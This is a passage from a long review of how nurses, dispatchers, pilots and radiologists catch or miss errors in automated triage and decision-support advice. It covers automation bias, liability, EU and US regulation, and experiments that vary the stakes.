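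In the earlier example of the woman with nausea, if the nurse accepts the software's level 3, the chart will show only that a nurse assigned level 3 to a patient who needed level 2. Nurses make that mistake without AI too, so a reviewer has no particular reason to ask what the software recommended. The reviewer may also be unable to find out unless the hospital stored the recommendation as it appeared on the screen. If the nurse overrides the software instead, the woman gets prompt care and there is no harm to report.

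This invented example shows how many errors could go unreported in this way. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 dangerously low recommendations in a year. Nurses override 800 of them and accept the other 200, and 20 of the patients in those 200 cases come to harm. If staff report half of those 20 cases, and one report in five mentions the software, the developer or regulator hears of two cases. The 800 overrides contain far more information about the tool's weaknesses, but none would appear in the incident system.

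Hospitals could recover some of this information by adding two questions to their incident forms, asking whether software made a recommendation and what it was. They could also count caught errors as near misses, although busy nurses have little time to report errors that did no harm.

### What nurses say about disagreeing

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 triage nurses at two large Shanghai hospitals. Ten had used an AI triage system. Those users said they could change its result when it conflicted with their judgement, but that no clear rule set the limits of this right. They also did not know who would be responsible if something went wrong. One nurse asked who would be responsible if she followed the system's prompts strictly and the patient's treatment was delayed.

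Mao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses may follow the software because they lack experience, while senior nurses may recognise an error but hesitate to change the result for fear of a dispute. This is plausible, but the researchers interviewed nurses and did not watch them work. Head nurses also helped recruit the participants, so the participants may have been careful about what they said.

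Psychological safety is the belief that one can speak up or disagree without being punished or humiliated. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* measured it among triage nurses at the nine Shanghai departments that were piloting the same AI system. The analysis covers 162 of the 196 eligible nurses, all of whom had used the tool for at least three months. They rated statements from 1 to 7 on whether they could use the tool, question it, or report concerns about it without fear of blame.

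Nurses who felt safer to disagree viewed the tool more favourably. A one standard deviation increase in psychological safety was associated with a 0.40 standard deviation increase in favourability, after adjustment for how well the tool fitted the nurse's work and how clear its explanations seemed. The association was slightly stronger for fit with triage work (0.48) and about the same for perceived explainability (0.39).

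Nurses with a favourable attitude were also more likely to intend to keep using the tool. This link seemed weaker among nurses who worried more about clinical errors, unclear law and their own accountability (a coefficient of 0.49, compared with 0.77 among those who worried less), but the difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. On their own, these worries had almost no relationship with attitude or intention.

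These are all stated attitudes and intentions. The nurses answered every question in one sitting, so someone who was generally happy at work may have given high ratings throughout. Intending to use a tool also doesn't show readiness to overrule it, because a nurse who accepts every recommendation and one who checks them all could both plan to keep using it. The survey did not compare the nurses' answers with their actual overrides, and that comparison would be the obvious next step.

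Surveys of people further from the triage desk are less informative. Petrica, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage: perspective of human professionals*, analysed answers from 151 medical and technical respondents recruited through professional networks starting in Romania. Only 24 worked or trained in emergency medicine, and 61 were students. Eight of the 82 medical respondents thought AI could play no role in emergency triage. This reflects general attitudes and gives little idea of what a nurse does when the AI shows the wrong triage level.

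According to OR Manager (2025), a trade publication for surgical managers, the American union National Nurses United has held more than 20 demonstrations, where its demands included formal protection for nurses who override AI recommendations. Managers who introduced the triage tool KATE AI assured nurses that they would be protected if they overrode it, but it is unknown whether this led nurses to override it more often or more accurately.

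### The explanations clinicians ask for

One of the Shanghai nurses said that she and her colleagues did not know the logic behind AI's judgements, though they did not distrust AI itself. Beebe had a similar complaint about the BioButton. Both wanted to know why the software had produced its output, and they seem to need that information to spot an error.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care units what they wanted from explanations. None had used AI-driven decision support, though most had used simpler scoring tools. They wanted explanations that were clear, plausible and useful for deciding what to do, especially when a patient's condition was complex. Some thought junior staff needed explanations most. The participants expected to need explanations less as they became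 familiar with a tool and learned how accurate it was.

The participants also saw alerts about patients who were going to deteriorate, each alert with two explanations produced by different methods. For one patient, the first explanation included the vital sign that had triggered the alarm and the second did not. Such discrepancies did not greatly trouble the participants as long as the alert was accurate.

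Every alert in the exercise was correct, but in practice clinicians have to decide whether an alert is correct, and may use the explanation to do so. The interviews therefore show which explanations clinicians would welcome, but not which ones would help them catch an error. If two methods give different reasons for the same alert, at least one may be a poor guide to how the model works. In the Vienna experiment, physicians recalled trusting the software more when it came with a chart of random values.

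### Who is liable

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an analysis in The BMJ, describes a specialist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. A specialist who overrides it has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable for delaying the diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right.

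A triage nurse faces the same problem with less time. In many countries, a court deciding whether she was negligent would ask what a reasonable nurse would have done in her position. She can't count on the software as a defence if she follows a wrong recommendation, because the final decision was hers. If she rejects a correct one, the hospital may have a timed record of the advice. Courts have largely not settled how to weigh either fact, and what they expect of a reasonable nurse could change as the tools become more accurate and more common.

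The Shanghai survey proposes that hospitals consider protecting nurses who follow the hospital's protocol in good faith when the AI turns out to be wrong. That seems fair, but unless hospitals also protect nurses who override the AI in good faith, following it would be safer for the nurse even when disagreeing was safer for the patient. Holm and colleagues favour no-fault compensation, under which an injured patient can receive payment without proving who was to blame.

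### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, meaning they are legal but carry extra duties. Under point 5(d) of Annex III, these include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending emergency services, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of what counts as high-risk. Software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition is high-risk even if it only assists the call-taker. This description closely fits the Copenhagen system. Software that transcribes a call and picks out keywords, without classifying the call, falls outside point 5(d). A tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment.

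Adding a clinician to approve the output doesn't remove a tool from the high-risk class, as the law firm Osborne Clarke notes in *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The classification requires human oversight, among other duties.

Article 14 of the Act sets out that duty. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. But awareness alone may achieve little, since even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial scored lower when the AI's suggestions contained errors.

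These duties do not yet apply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI covered by existing product-safety law, including many medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

Triage software can belong to both groups. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as placing a triage tool that is also a medical device under both sets of rules, so the earlier date would presumably apply. But under the draft, point 5(d) applies to triage systems that are not medical devices, which could be read as leaving those that are medical devices to the later date. The Commission's consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the final text may settle the question.

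The Act will also require developers to report serious incidents, although medical devices will remain largely under their own reporting rules. Either way, someone first has to connect the harm to the software. A hospital that records only the nurse's final triage level may never make that connection.

### The American rules

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain kinds of signal. It must work from medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

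The last condition is hard to meet in an emergency. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as outside the exemption because a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The 2022 version explicitly linked time pressure to automation bias. The 2026 revision is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but a clinician in an emergency is still unlikely to have time to review it.

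By this reasoning, software that alerts a call-taker to a possible cardiac arrest would almost certainly count as a device. A tool that recommends an acuity level probably would too, though a developer could argue that most level 3, 4 and 5 decisions are not time-critical. The guidance is the agency's interpretation of the law and is not itself binding. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that, in practice, emergency departments often use unregulated, locally developed risk scores.

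European law requires clinician review for every high-risk system and requires developers to make that review workable. The American exemption from regulatory scrutiny applies only where clinician review is realistic.

### The dispute over clinician review

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that clinician review shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who already have too little time and often can't see how the software works. In the Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call such oversight "symbolic rather than substantive", because time pressure and automation bias often reduce it to cursory approval.

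A more reliable tool may make the problem worse. In a brief on AI, the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails. It also warns of deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A nurse who has accepted sound recommendations for years could be less alert to a wrong one and less able to work out the right triage level herself.

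Review also takes time from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false by his estimate. Hospital policy requires staff to check every one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. (His employer, Kaiser Permanente, said that it tests and monitors its AI tools rigorously.)

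Some critics would drop mandatory review for certain decisions. According to Medical Economics, an American magazine for physicians, they argue that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make the results worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Supporters of this view include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Both Khoslas have an obvious commercial interest in the outcome.

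The Swedish ambulance trial offers some support for this argument in triage, because dispatchers would have chosen the sickest patient more often if they had followed every recommendation. But "better" is harder to define when the tool and the clinician make different errors. The Copenhagen model caught more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers but raised far more false alarms, so removing the dispatchers from the decision would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

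If the AI alone set the triage level, the hospital would also still need the nurse, because most triage software depends on what she measures and writes down. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models lack important information that clinicians can see, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Someone would still need to notice when that information contradicted the AI's level.

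In a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, 99% of physicians said they should retain final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. This shows what physicians would accept, but not whether their review catches errors.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who set four conditions for review to work. The clinician must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. They want hospitals to consider these conditions from when they buy a tool until they retire it.

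A hospital could test each condition before relying on its nurses as a safeguard, by asking them which facts the tool ignores, timing an override on a busy evening, and checking what happened to the last nurse who refused to follow an alert. In Hart's emergency department, a nurse knew enough to recognise the danger and had time to object, but he lacked the authority to change the order until a physician happened to overhear him.

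## Experiments that vary what is at stake

Mistakes in triage can kill, but most experiments on AI advice involve no danger. If danger changes how people treat advice, results from harmless tasks may not apply to triage. Comparing studies from different settings can't show whether it does, because the tasks, tools and people also differ, as they did between the Copenhagen and Swedish trials. A better test keeps the task the same and changes only what is at stake. Researchers have run several such experiments, mostly with non-clinicians.

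### What "risk" can mean

For the 68-year-old woman with nausea, severity is how badly waiting could harm her if she is having a heart attack, and probability is the chance that she is having one. The two possible errors also differ in how much harm they do, because mistaking a heart attack for a stomach bug could kill her, while the opposite error would tie up a bed for an hour or two. Finally, the nurse herself risks being blamed.

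An experiment can change any of these without the others, and they may affect behaviour differently. The effect of blame is the least predictable. If a hospital reprimands nurses for missed heart attacks but never for long queues, nurses have a reason to assign more urgent levels. If it investigates only cases where a nurse overrode the software, they have a reason to accept the software's recommendation, whether it is more or less urgent than the level they would have chosen.

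### The escalation threshold

How sure should a nurse be before she escalates, meaning that she gives a patient a more urgent level? Let *p* be the chance that the patient is seriously ill, C_under the cost of missing the illness, and C_over the cost of escalating needlessly. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_over, and not escalating has an expected cost of *p* × C_under. Escalating is the better choice when the second is larger, which rearranges to:

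*p* > C_over ÷ (C_over + C_under)

| A miss costs this many times as much as a needless escalation | Escalate when the chance of serious illness is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Nobody knows the true ratio, and it changes during a shift. When the department is full, a needless escalation may delay someone who is really ill. If that doubles the harm from a needless escalation, the 5% threshold rises to 9.5%.

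At a threshold of 5%, "more urgent" advice is worth following even if it is wrong for 18 patients out of 20, while "less urgent" advice is worth following only if it is wrong for fewer than one in 20. A nurse can therefore sensibly accept "more urgent" advice readily and check "less urgent" advice, even when both come from the same tool.

A clinician also has more to lose by misjudging the tool when its advice is reassuring. Suppose a needless escalation counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 19. If she believes that 3% of the patients the tool calls less urgent are seriously ill, but the true figure is 10%, the expected loss from accepting that advice is 1.9 per patient, not the 0.57 she assumes. If she believes that 20% of the patients it calls more urgent are seriously ill, and the true figure is again 10%, the expected loss from accepting is 0.9 rather than 0.8, and it can never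 exceed 1.

If missing an emergency and escalating unnecessarily both become ten times as harmful, the threshold for escalating a patient stays the same. A nurse then has reason to take more care over each patient, but not to escalate more often. Most of the experiments below raised the stakes in roughly this way, so they are better tests of how much effort people make than of how cautious they are.

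### Whether clinicians lean that way

The Copenhagen alerts advised dispatchers to treat calls as more urgent, and the dispatchers did not accept this advice readily. On average, a call that triggered an alert had a 17.8% chance of being a cardiac arrest, which justifies a full response if missing an arrest is at least 4.6 times as bad as responding needlessly. But dispatchers had already recognised most of the arrests behind those alerts. Following every remaining alert would have meant about 28 needless responses for each extra arrest found, which is worthwhile only if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as bad. The figures are consistent with either a fair judgement about scarce ambulances or neglect of good advice.

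In the CORONET experiment, most clinicians accepted dangerous "less urgent" advice and sent home the patient with lymphoma. But both planted errors pointed towards discharge, so the result can't show whether the clinicians would have been less likely to question a wrong recommendation to admit.

No published triage experiment appears to have given clinicians equally reliable advice toward higher and lower urgency and compared how often they followed each. Hospitals that use TriageGO could check their override records for a difference, but they would also need to know how accurate the tool's high-urgency and low-urgency recommendations were, since nurses may override one kind more often simply because it is less accurate.

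### A fall from 70 metres

Changing severity alone is difficult because researchers can't expose participants to real danger. A laboratory in Berlin came close by using virtual reality to vary the height of a possible fall. The 65 participants played operators who had to walk along a ramp to repair equipment on another planet. The ramp was sometimes half a metre above the ground and sometimes 70 metres. Before stepping out, they had to diagnose the atmosphere and choose a protective coating for the ramp. If they chose wrongly and did not turn back in time, the ramp broke and they fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white.

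An automated aid helped with the diagnosis. For one group, it only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to take some readings themselves. It gave the other group a complete diagnosis and the recipe for the coating. That group could have skipped the readings, although the instructions told everyone to verify the aid's diagnosis.

People who received the complete diagnosis checked more of the relevant readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, and took about four seconds longer over each repair. Height made little difference to the other group, who had to check anyway. Even at 70 metres, people with the complete diagnosis checked less than the other group, and their checking declined during the session, though more slowly than at half a metre.

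The aid was always right, so the experiment could show whether people looked for errors but not whether they would have found one. The researchers also excluded three people who never checked a reading. Their behaviour was unusual, but it was also the clearest case of the complacency the experiment was meant to study.

### Stated trust and behaviour

Participants checked the aid more at 70 metres, but they rated their trust in it about the same at both heights. From the questionnaire alone, danger would have seemed to make no difference.

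Trust is an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of following advice. Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) argue in a review that trust is needed only where there is real or perceived risk. They distinguish situational risk, which people see in the situation itself, from relational risk, which they see in their relationship with a particular system. In the few studies they found, situational risk affected how far people relied on automation, and relational risk was associated with much lower trust. A triage nurse could see high situational risk with a very sick patient but little relational risk if the software has worked well for her.

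Risk may also determine whether trust affects behaviour at all. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016), 88 people flew a simulated aircraft while an alarm system monitored for problems. The alarm was right either 90% or 60% of the time, and its errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly missed problems for others. Half of the participants, the high-risk group, were told that performing poorly would lengthen the session without extra pay.

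The researchers measured compliance, meaning how often people acted when the alarm sounded, and reliance, meaning how often they carried on when it was silent. In triage, complying wrongly resembles an error of commission, and relying wrongly resembles an error of omission. False alarms reduced compliance, and misses reduced reliance. The researchers then tested whether the alarm's errors changed behaviour because they changed people's trust. For false alarms, some components of people's stated trust explained the change, but only in the high-risk group.

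One reason could be that checking takes effort. A person with nothing to lose may follow an alarm she distrusts because checking it isn't worth the effort, but when a mistake has consequences, her distrust gives her a reason to check. Each risk group had only 44 people, so the pattern needs to be replicated. It does fit Wiczorek and Manzey's finding that people's responses to alarms varied with how reliable they thought the alarms were, with no detectable role for trust.

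*The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, also finds that participants gave higher trust ratings to a more reliable alarm. But neither account reports an overall difference in how much the high-risk and low-risk groups followed the alarm.

In a similar flight experiment with 40 people, researchers threatened half of them with having to repeat the session. The threatened group felt more at risk, but their trust ratings were not clearly different overall. When the flying became harder, trust in the alarm rose slightly in the threatened group and fell slightly in the other. There was no clear evidence that the threat changed how many errors people made.

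### Money and an invented disease

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) came closest to a medical decision, though its 52 participants were members of the public. They looked at X-ray-like pictures of imaginary creatures made of blocks and decided whether each had a bone disease. Diagnosis required at least two symptoms from a list. Participants judged 40 pictures without help, then the same pictures in a different order with AI advice, which was right for 28 and wrong for 12.

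In Johnson's experiment, for 24 people, the disease was mild, the treatment was low-risk, and the bonus was £1.50 for being right at least 75% of the time. For the other 28, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive, and the bonus was £4.50 for being right at least 90% of the time. Johnson expected the second group to take longer, be more accurate, trust the AI less and follow fewer of its mistakes.

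Participants took longer when the stakes were high, but they were no more accurate. Their median trust rating was the same at both levels (3.38 on a five-point scale), and they gave more wrong answers at high stakes when the AI was wrong. Among those who first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time at low stakes and 33% at high stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = .054).

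At low stakes, each standard deviation of extra thinking time roughly tripled the odds that people would keep a correct answer (an odds ratio of 3.09). At high stakes, the published coefficients give an odds ratio of 0.99 (3.09 multiplied by 0.32), so extra time neither helped nor harmed. They don't support Johnson's conclusion that, at high stakes, people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they thought.

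The experiment also can't show which change mattered, because the second group had a larger bonus, a stricter target and a more frightening disease all at once. Following the AI every time would have given the right answer for 70% of the pictures, which earned part of the bonus in the first group and none in the second, so the second group had a good reason to be more critical of the AI. Yet both groups gave the importance of the task a median rating of 5 out of 5, so the group with the imaginary mild disease may have taken it just as seriously.

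### When the advice is nearly always wrong

A much larger set of experiments found that money made people more resistant to wrong advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their AI almost always got wrong.

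In the fourth of five experiments, 843 people answered six questions each. Some earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". They saw a reminder of these rules before every question.

| | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
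| Times they asked the AI, out of six | – | – | 5.27 | 4.53 |

With money at stake, people asked the AI less often and were right more often, but they still hardly ever admitted that they didn't know. The reward and the penalty were equal, so by the same reasoning as for the escalation threshold, answering paid only if the chance of being right was above 50%. When people with access to the AI answered, they were right about one time in six, so they should have declined nearly every question.

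Money also did not make participants much less confident. In the study that measured confidence, it averaged 73.5 among people who could use the AI and were working for money, and 37.7 among those who did not have the AI.

Nurses often can't decline to choose a triage level, but they can take similar steps, such as asking a colleague or reassessing the patient in ten minutes. An on-screen recommendation could discourage those steps too if it makes people feel they know enough. The London sepsis simulation gives some reason to doubt this, because its doctors wanted help more often after seeing unsafe advice, although asking had no downside for them.

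In the last study, the advice appeared automatically, as it would on most triage screens. Financial incentives raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so their benefit did not depend on letting people avoid the AI. However, the advice was almost never right, so people who had simply become suspicious of everything would have scored about as well as people who had learned to spot errors. In triage, where most advice is sound, people who were suspicious of everything would often reject correct advice (under-reliance).

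### Why higher stakes push people both ways

The direction of the effect also varies across other experiments. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found that people avoided an algorithm more often when the decisions described to them had more serious consequences, and that this avoidance lowered their chances of success. In a route-planning task by Perkins and colleagues (2010), people relied less on the automated planner when the road was more hazardous. But when Lyons and Stokes (2012) raised the danger of attack in a military navigation task, people relied more on an automated tool and less on a human adviser. The human adviser gave no reasons and, in the dangerous condition, always contradicted the record of earlier attacks, so people may have rejected the advice because it was bad rather than because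 it came from a human.

Some of the disagreement may arise because deciding whether to use an algorithm at all is different from deciding whether to contradict one that has just given an answer. Because lives are at stake, a nurse might both vote against buying a triage tool and, once it is in use, accept its recommendations on a busy night.

It may also matter whether people can check the answer. In the Berlin experiment, people could find out whether the aid was right by taking a few readings, and they took more when the fall was longer. In Johnson's experiment, looking again at an ambiguous picture might not have shown whether the AI was right. Johnson suggests that people who could not confirm their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure, perhaps to share the responsibility.

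If that is right, higher stakes mainly make people try harder, which helps only when they have something useful to do. A dispatcher who doubts an alert can ask again whether the patient is breathing. A nurse who doubts the software's level 3 rating for a woman with vague nausea can get an ECG if her hospital allows it. If she can only think about the case for longer, the seriousness of the decision may make the software's answer more tempting. This is a conjecture, because no experiment has yet varied both the stakes and the chance to check.

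### People judging an expert whom AI corrects

The fear of blame is harder to create in a laboratory, but two preprints from Colorado State University are indirectly relevant. The participants were members of the public who watched an expert work with an AI and then rated both. They were not clinicians deciding whether to trust an AI, and the AI never made a mistake.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people play students planning their courses with an adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed that a course was not allowed. The error came to light when the adviser looked in a rule book, when the adviser asked an AI to check, or when an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it. The final timetable was always valid.

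People trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again, even though the mistake had not harmed them. They did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake. AI involvement did not significantly reduce the penalty for the adviser, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

In the second preprint, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment to a medical setting. They asked 166 people to imagine being patients and showed them a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. The technician made two errors or none, and corrected any errors with the help of a reference book, an AI consulted on request, or an AI that monitored the scan throughout. They then compared participants' ratings with those from the advising study.

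The two studies had eight ratings of the expert in common. Errors lowered all eight, and none of the drops differed significantly between advising and medicine. This does not prove that the drops were equal. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of stakes, because one study used an interactive exercise and the other a video, and the experts and their mistakes were different.

The two settings differed most clearly in how the AI's involvement affected ratings of expertise. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 when the AI monitored automatically, 4.99 when the technician asked for it, and 4.61 when there was no AI. In advising, all three ratings were close to 5.8. Kim and colleagues explicitly decline to attribute this difference to medical risk. A few participants said that asking the AI looked like uncertainty or inexperience, while others thought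 it showed care.

The results suggest that correcting a triage nurse in front of a patient could reduce that patient's confidence in her, even when no harm follows. Asking for a check did not measurably lower the technician's ratings compared with working alone. Neither study measured whom participants would blame, and a nurse may worry more about her manager or a court than about the patient's opinion of her.

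### How small the stakes were

Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz could win at most 60 cents. Johnson's participants had £4.50 at stake, and the pilots in the simulators risked losing some time. The fall in Berlin was frightening but harmless, and Kim and colleagues' patients only imagined the scan. These stakes changed some behaviour, but the results do not show whether the effect would grow, level off or reverse at higher stakes.

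In the experiments with money, threats or a virtual fall, participants also mostly bore the consequences themselves, whereas in triage the patient bears the physical harm. The nurse faces guilt and possibly blame, which could have a different effect from losing a bonus.

In Berlin, people's sense of danger also faded between the first and last parts of a single session, most of all at 70 metres. A triage nurse makes similar decisions for years, nearly always without disaster, so the danger may come to feel routine, though one death may keep it vivid for the rest of her career. Two nurses could therefore assess the same patient and differ in how much they feel is at stake.

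## Comparison with aviation, radiology, military triage and patients on their own

Pilots, radiologists, military medics and people deciding at home whether to see a doctor also receive automated advice that is sometimes wrong. Comparing their work with triage can suggest which features of a job help people catch errors. The table covers five kinds of work.

| | Emergency department triage | Flying an airliner | Screening mammography | Mass-casualty triage | Patient at home |
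|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | A few minutes | Seconds to minutes | No patient waiting in the room | About a minute or less | Minutes to days |
| Independent evidence within reach | The patient, vital signs | Other instruments | The image, earlier images | The casualty, briefly | Own symptoms, no tests |
| When an error shows | Hours later, or never | Often during the same flight | Months or years later | Minutes to hours later, often unrecorded | Hours to weeks later |
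| How common AI errors are | 20 to 53% of levels in the Istanbul and Hong Kong tests | Rare in established systems | Uncommon per image, mostly false alarms | Little measured | Varies widely between tools |
| Costlier error | Usually under-triage | Usually a missed fault | Usually a missed cancer | Either, as each casualty treated delays another | Staying at home with an emergency |
| Second person checking | Rarely | Yes, the other pilot | Often, a second reader | Rarely | Sometimes a relative |
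| Who is harmed | The patient, or others waiting | Everyone on board, including the pilot | The woman screened | The casualty, or others waiting | The person deciding |

Few of these entries are measurements. Most are inferred from how the work is organised, and any effect on how people treat advice is a further assumption.

### Students in a simulated cockpit

Research on automation bias began with aviation. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights where they could make errors of omission and commission. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance didn't significantly change it, but pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Threatening nurses with blame may therefore not make them check an AI's advice more carefully.

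The clearest numbers come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. One hundred times during the session, a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker, and the student had to press the correct button.

Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong recommendation for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

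| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations, although a glance at the instruments would have shown that each one was wrong.

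On average, the students estimated that about 82% of the aid's recommendations were right, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The Shanghai triage nurses were unsure who would be responsible for a wrong AI recommendation, which may therefore affect how carefully they check, though nobody has tested this.

The aid still helped overall, because ordinary events were much more common than its failures. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If the students had behaved the same way at any error rate, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. Several of the triage tools described earlier were wrong more often than that. But a wrong triage level can be only slightly wrong, and nurses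 without a tool also make many more mistakes than these students did.

The experiment made checking easier than it is in triage, where no instrument always shows the correct acuity level. But the students had little training, and the joystick task demanded their attention throughout. Triage nurses know their job far better but are often interrupted. It isn't obvious which group would more easily catch a wrong recommendation.

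### A co-pilot and a warning

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka tested a similar arrangement with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong recommendations. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure.

The second student in each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. This extra work probably made the second student a worse monitor, but it resembles a busy triage area, where a colleague who could check a recommendation has her own patients. Skitka also points to research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. Two people watching the same screen may each leave the checking to the other.

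The experiment also compared three kinds of training. Students told they could check the aid's recommendations followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Students told they must check followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. A third group, taught about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them, followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. None of the training reduced errors of omission, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each recommendation had no effect on either kind of error.

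This supports narrow training in how automated advice misleads its users. Such training seems less likely to help a dispatcher who sees no alert, because the best of the three kinds of training did not help people notice what the aid failed to flag.

Later experiments challenged the view that automation bias is a single tendency. Chancey and Handley, for example, separated how people respond to an alarm from how they respond to silence. If a hospital reduces a tool's false alarms, nurses may therefore act on its alerts more readily without watching more closely for the cases it misses.

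### Radiologists in an experiment and in a screening programme

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

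| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still wrong more than half the time. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct advice would not find out that some of them were much better at resisting errors.

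The drop from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the radiologists never rated images without a suggestion. Correct suggestions probably raised the 80% figure, and some radiologists would have chosen the wrong category anyway. Experience also doesn't protect people in every setting. Mosier's team found that more experienced pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because they had learned not to look after years of reliable automation.

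Results from an actual screening programme were very different. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, to check whether more cancers had been missed with AI. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 without it, so the AI group did no worse. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so finding more cancers did not raise the rate of false alarms.

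Mammography has therefore produced both one of the most alarming experiments on AI advice and one of the most encouraging trials. The results probably differ mainly because Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong, while MASAI used a real system at its normal error rate. Radiologists could be poor at catching wrong advice and still find more cancers with a system that rarely gives it. MASAI's main results don't show how often the radiologists corrected the AI, so the trial is better evidence that radiologists and AI work well together than that radiologists catch the AI's errors.

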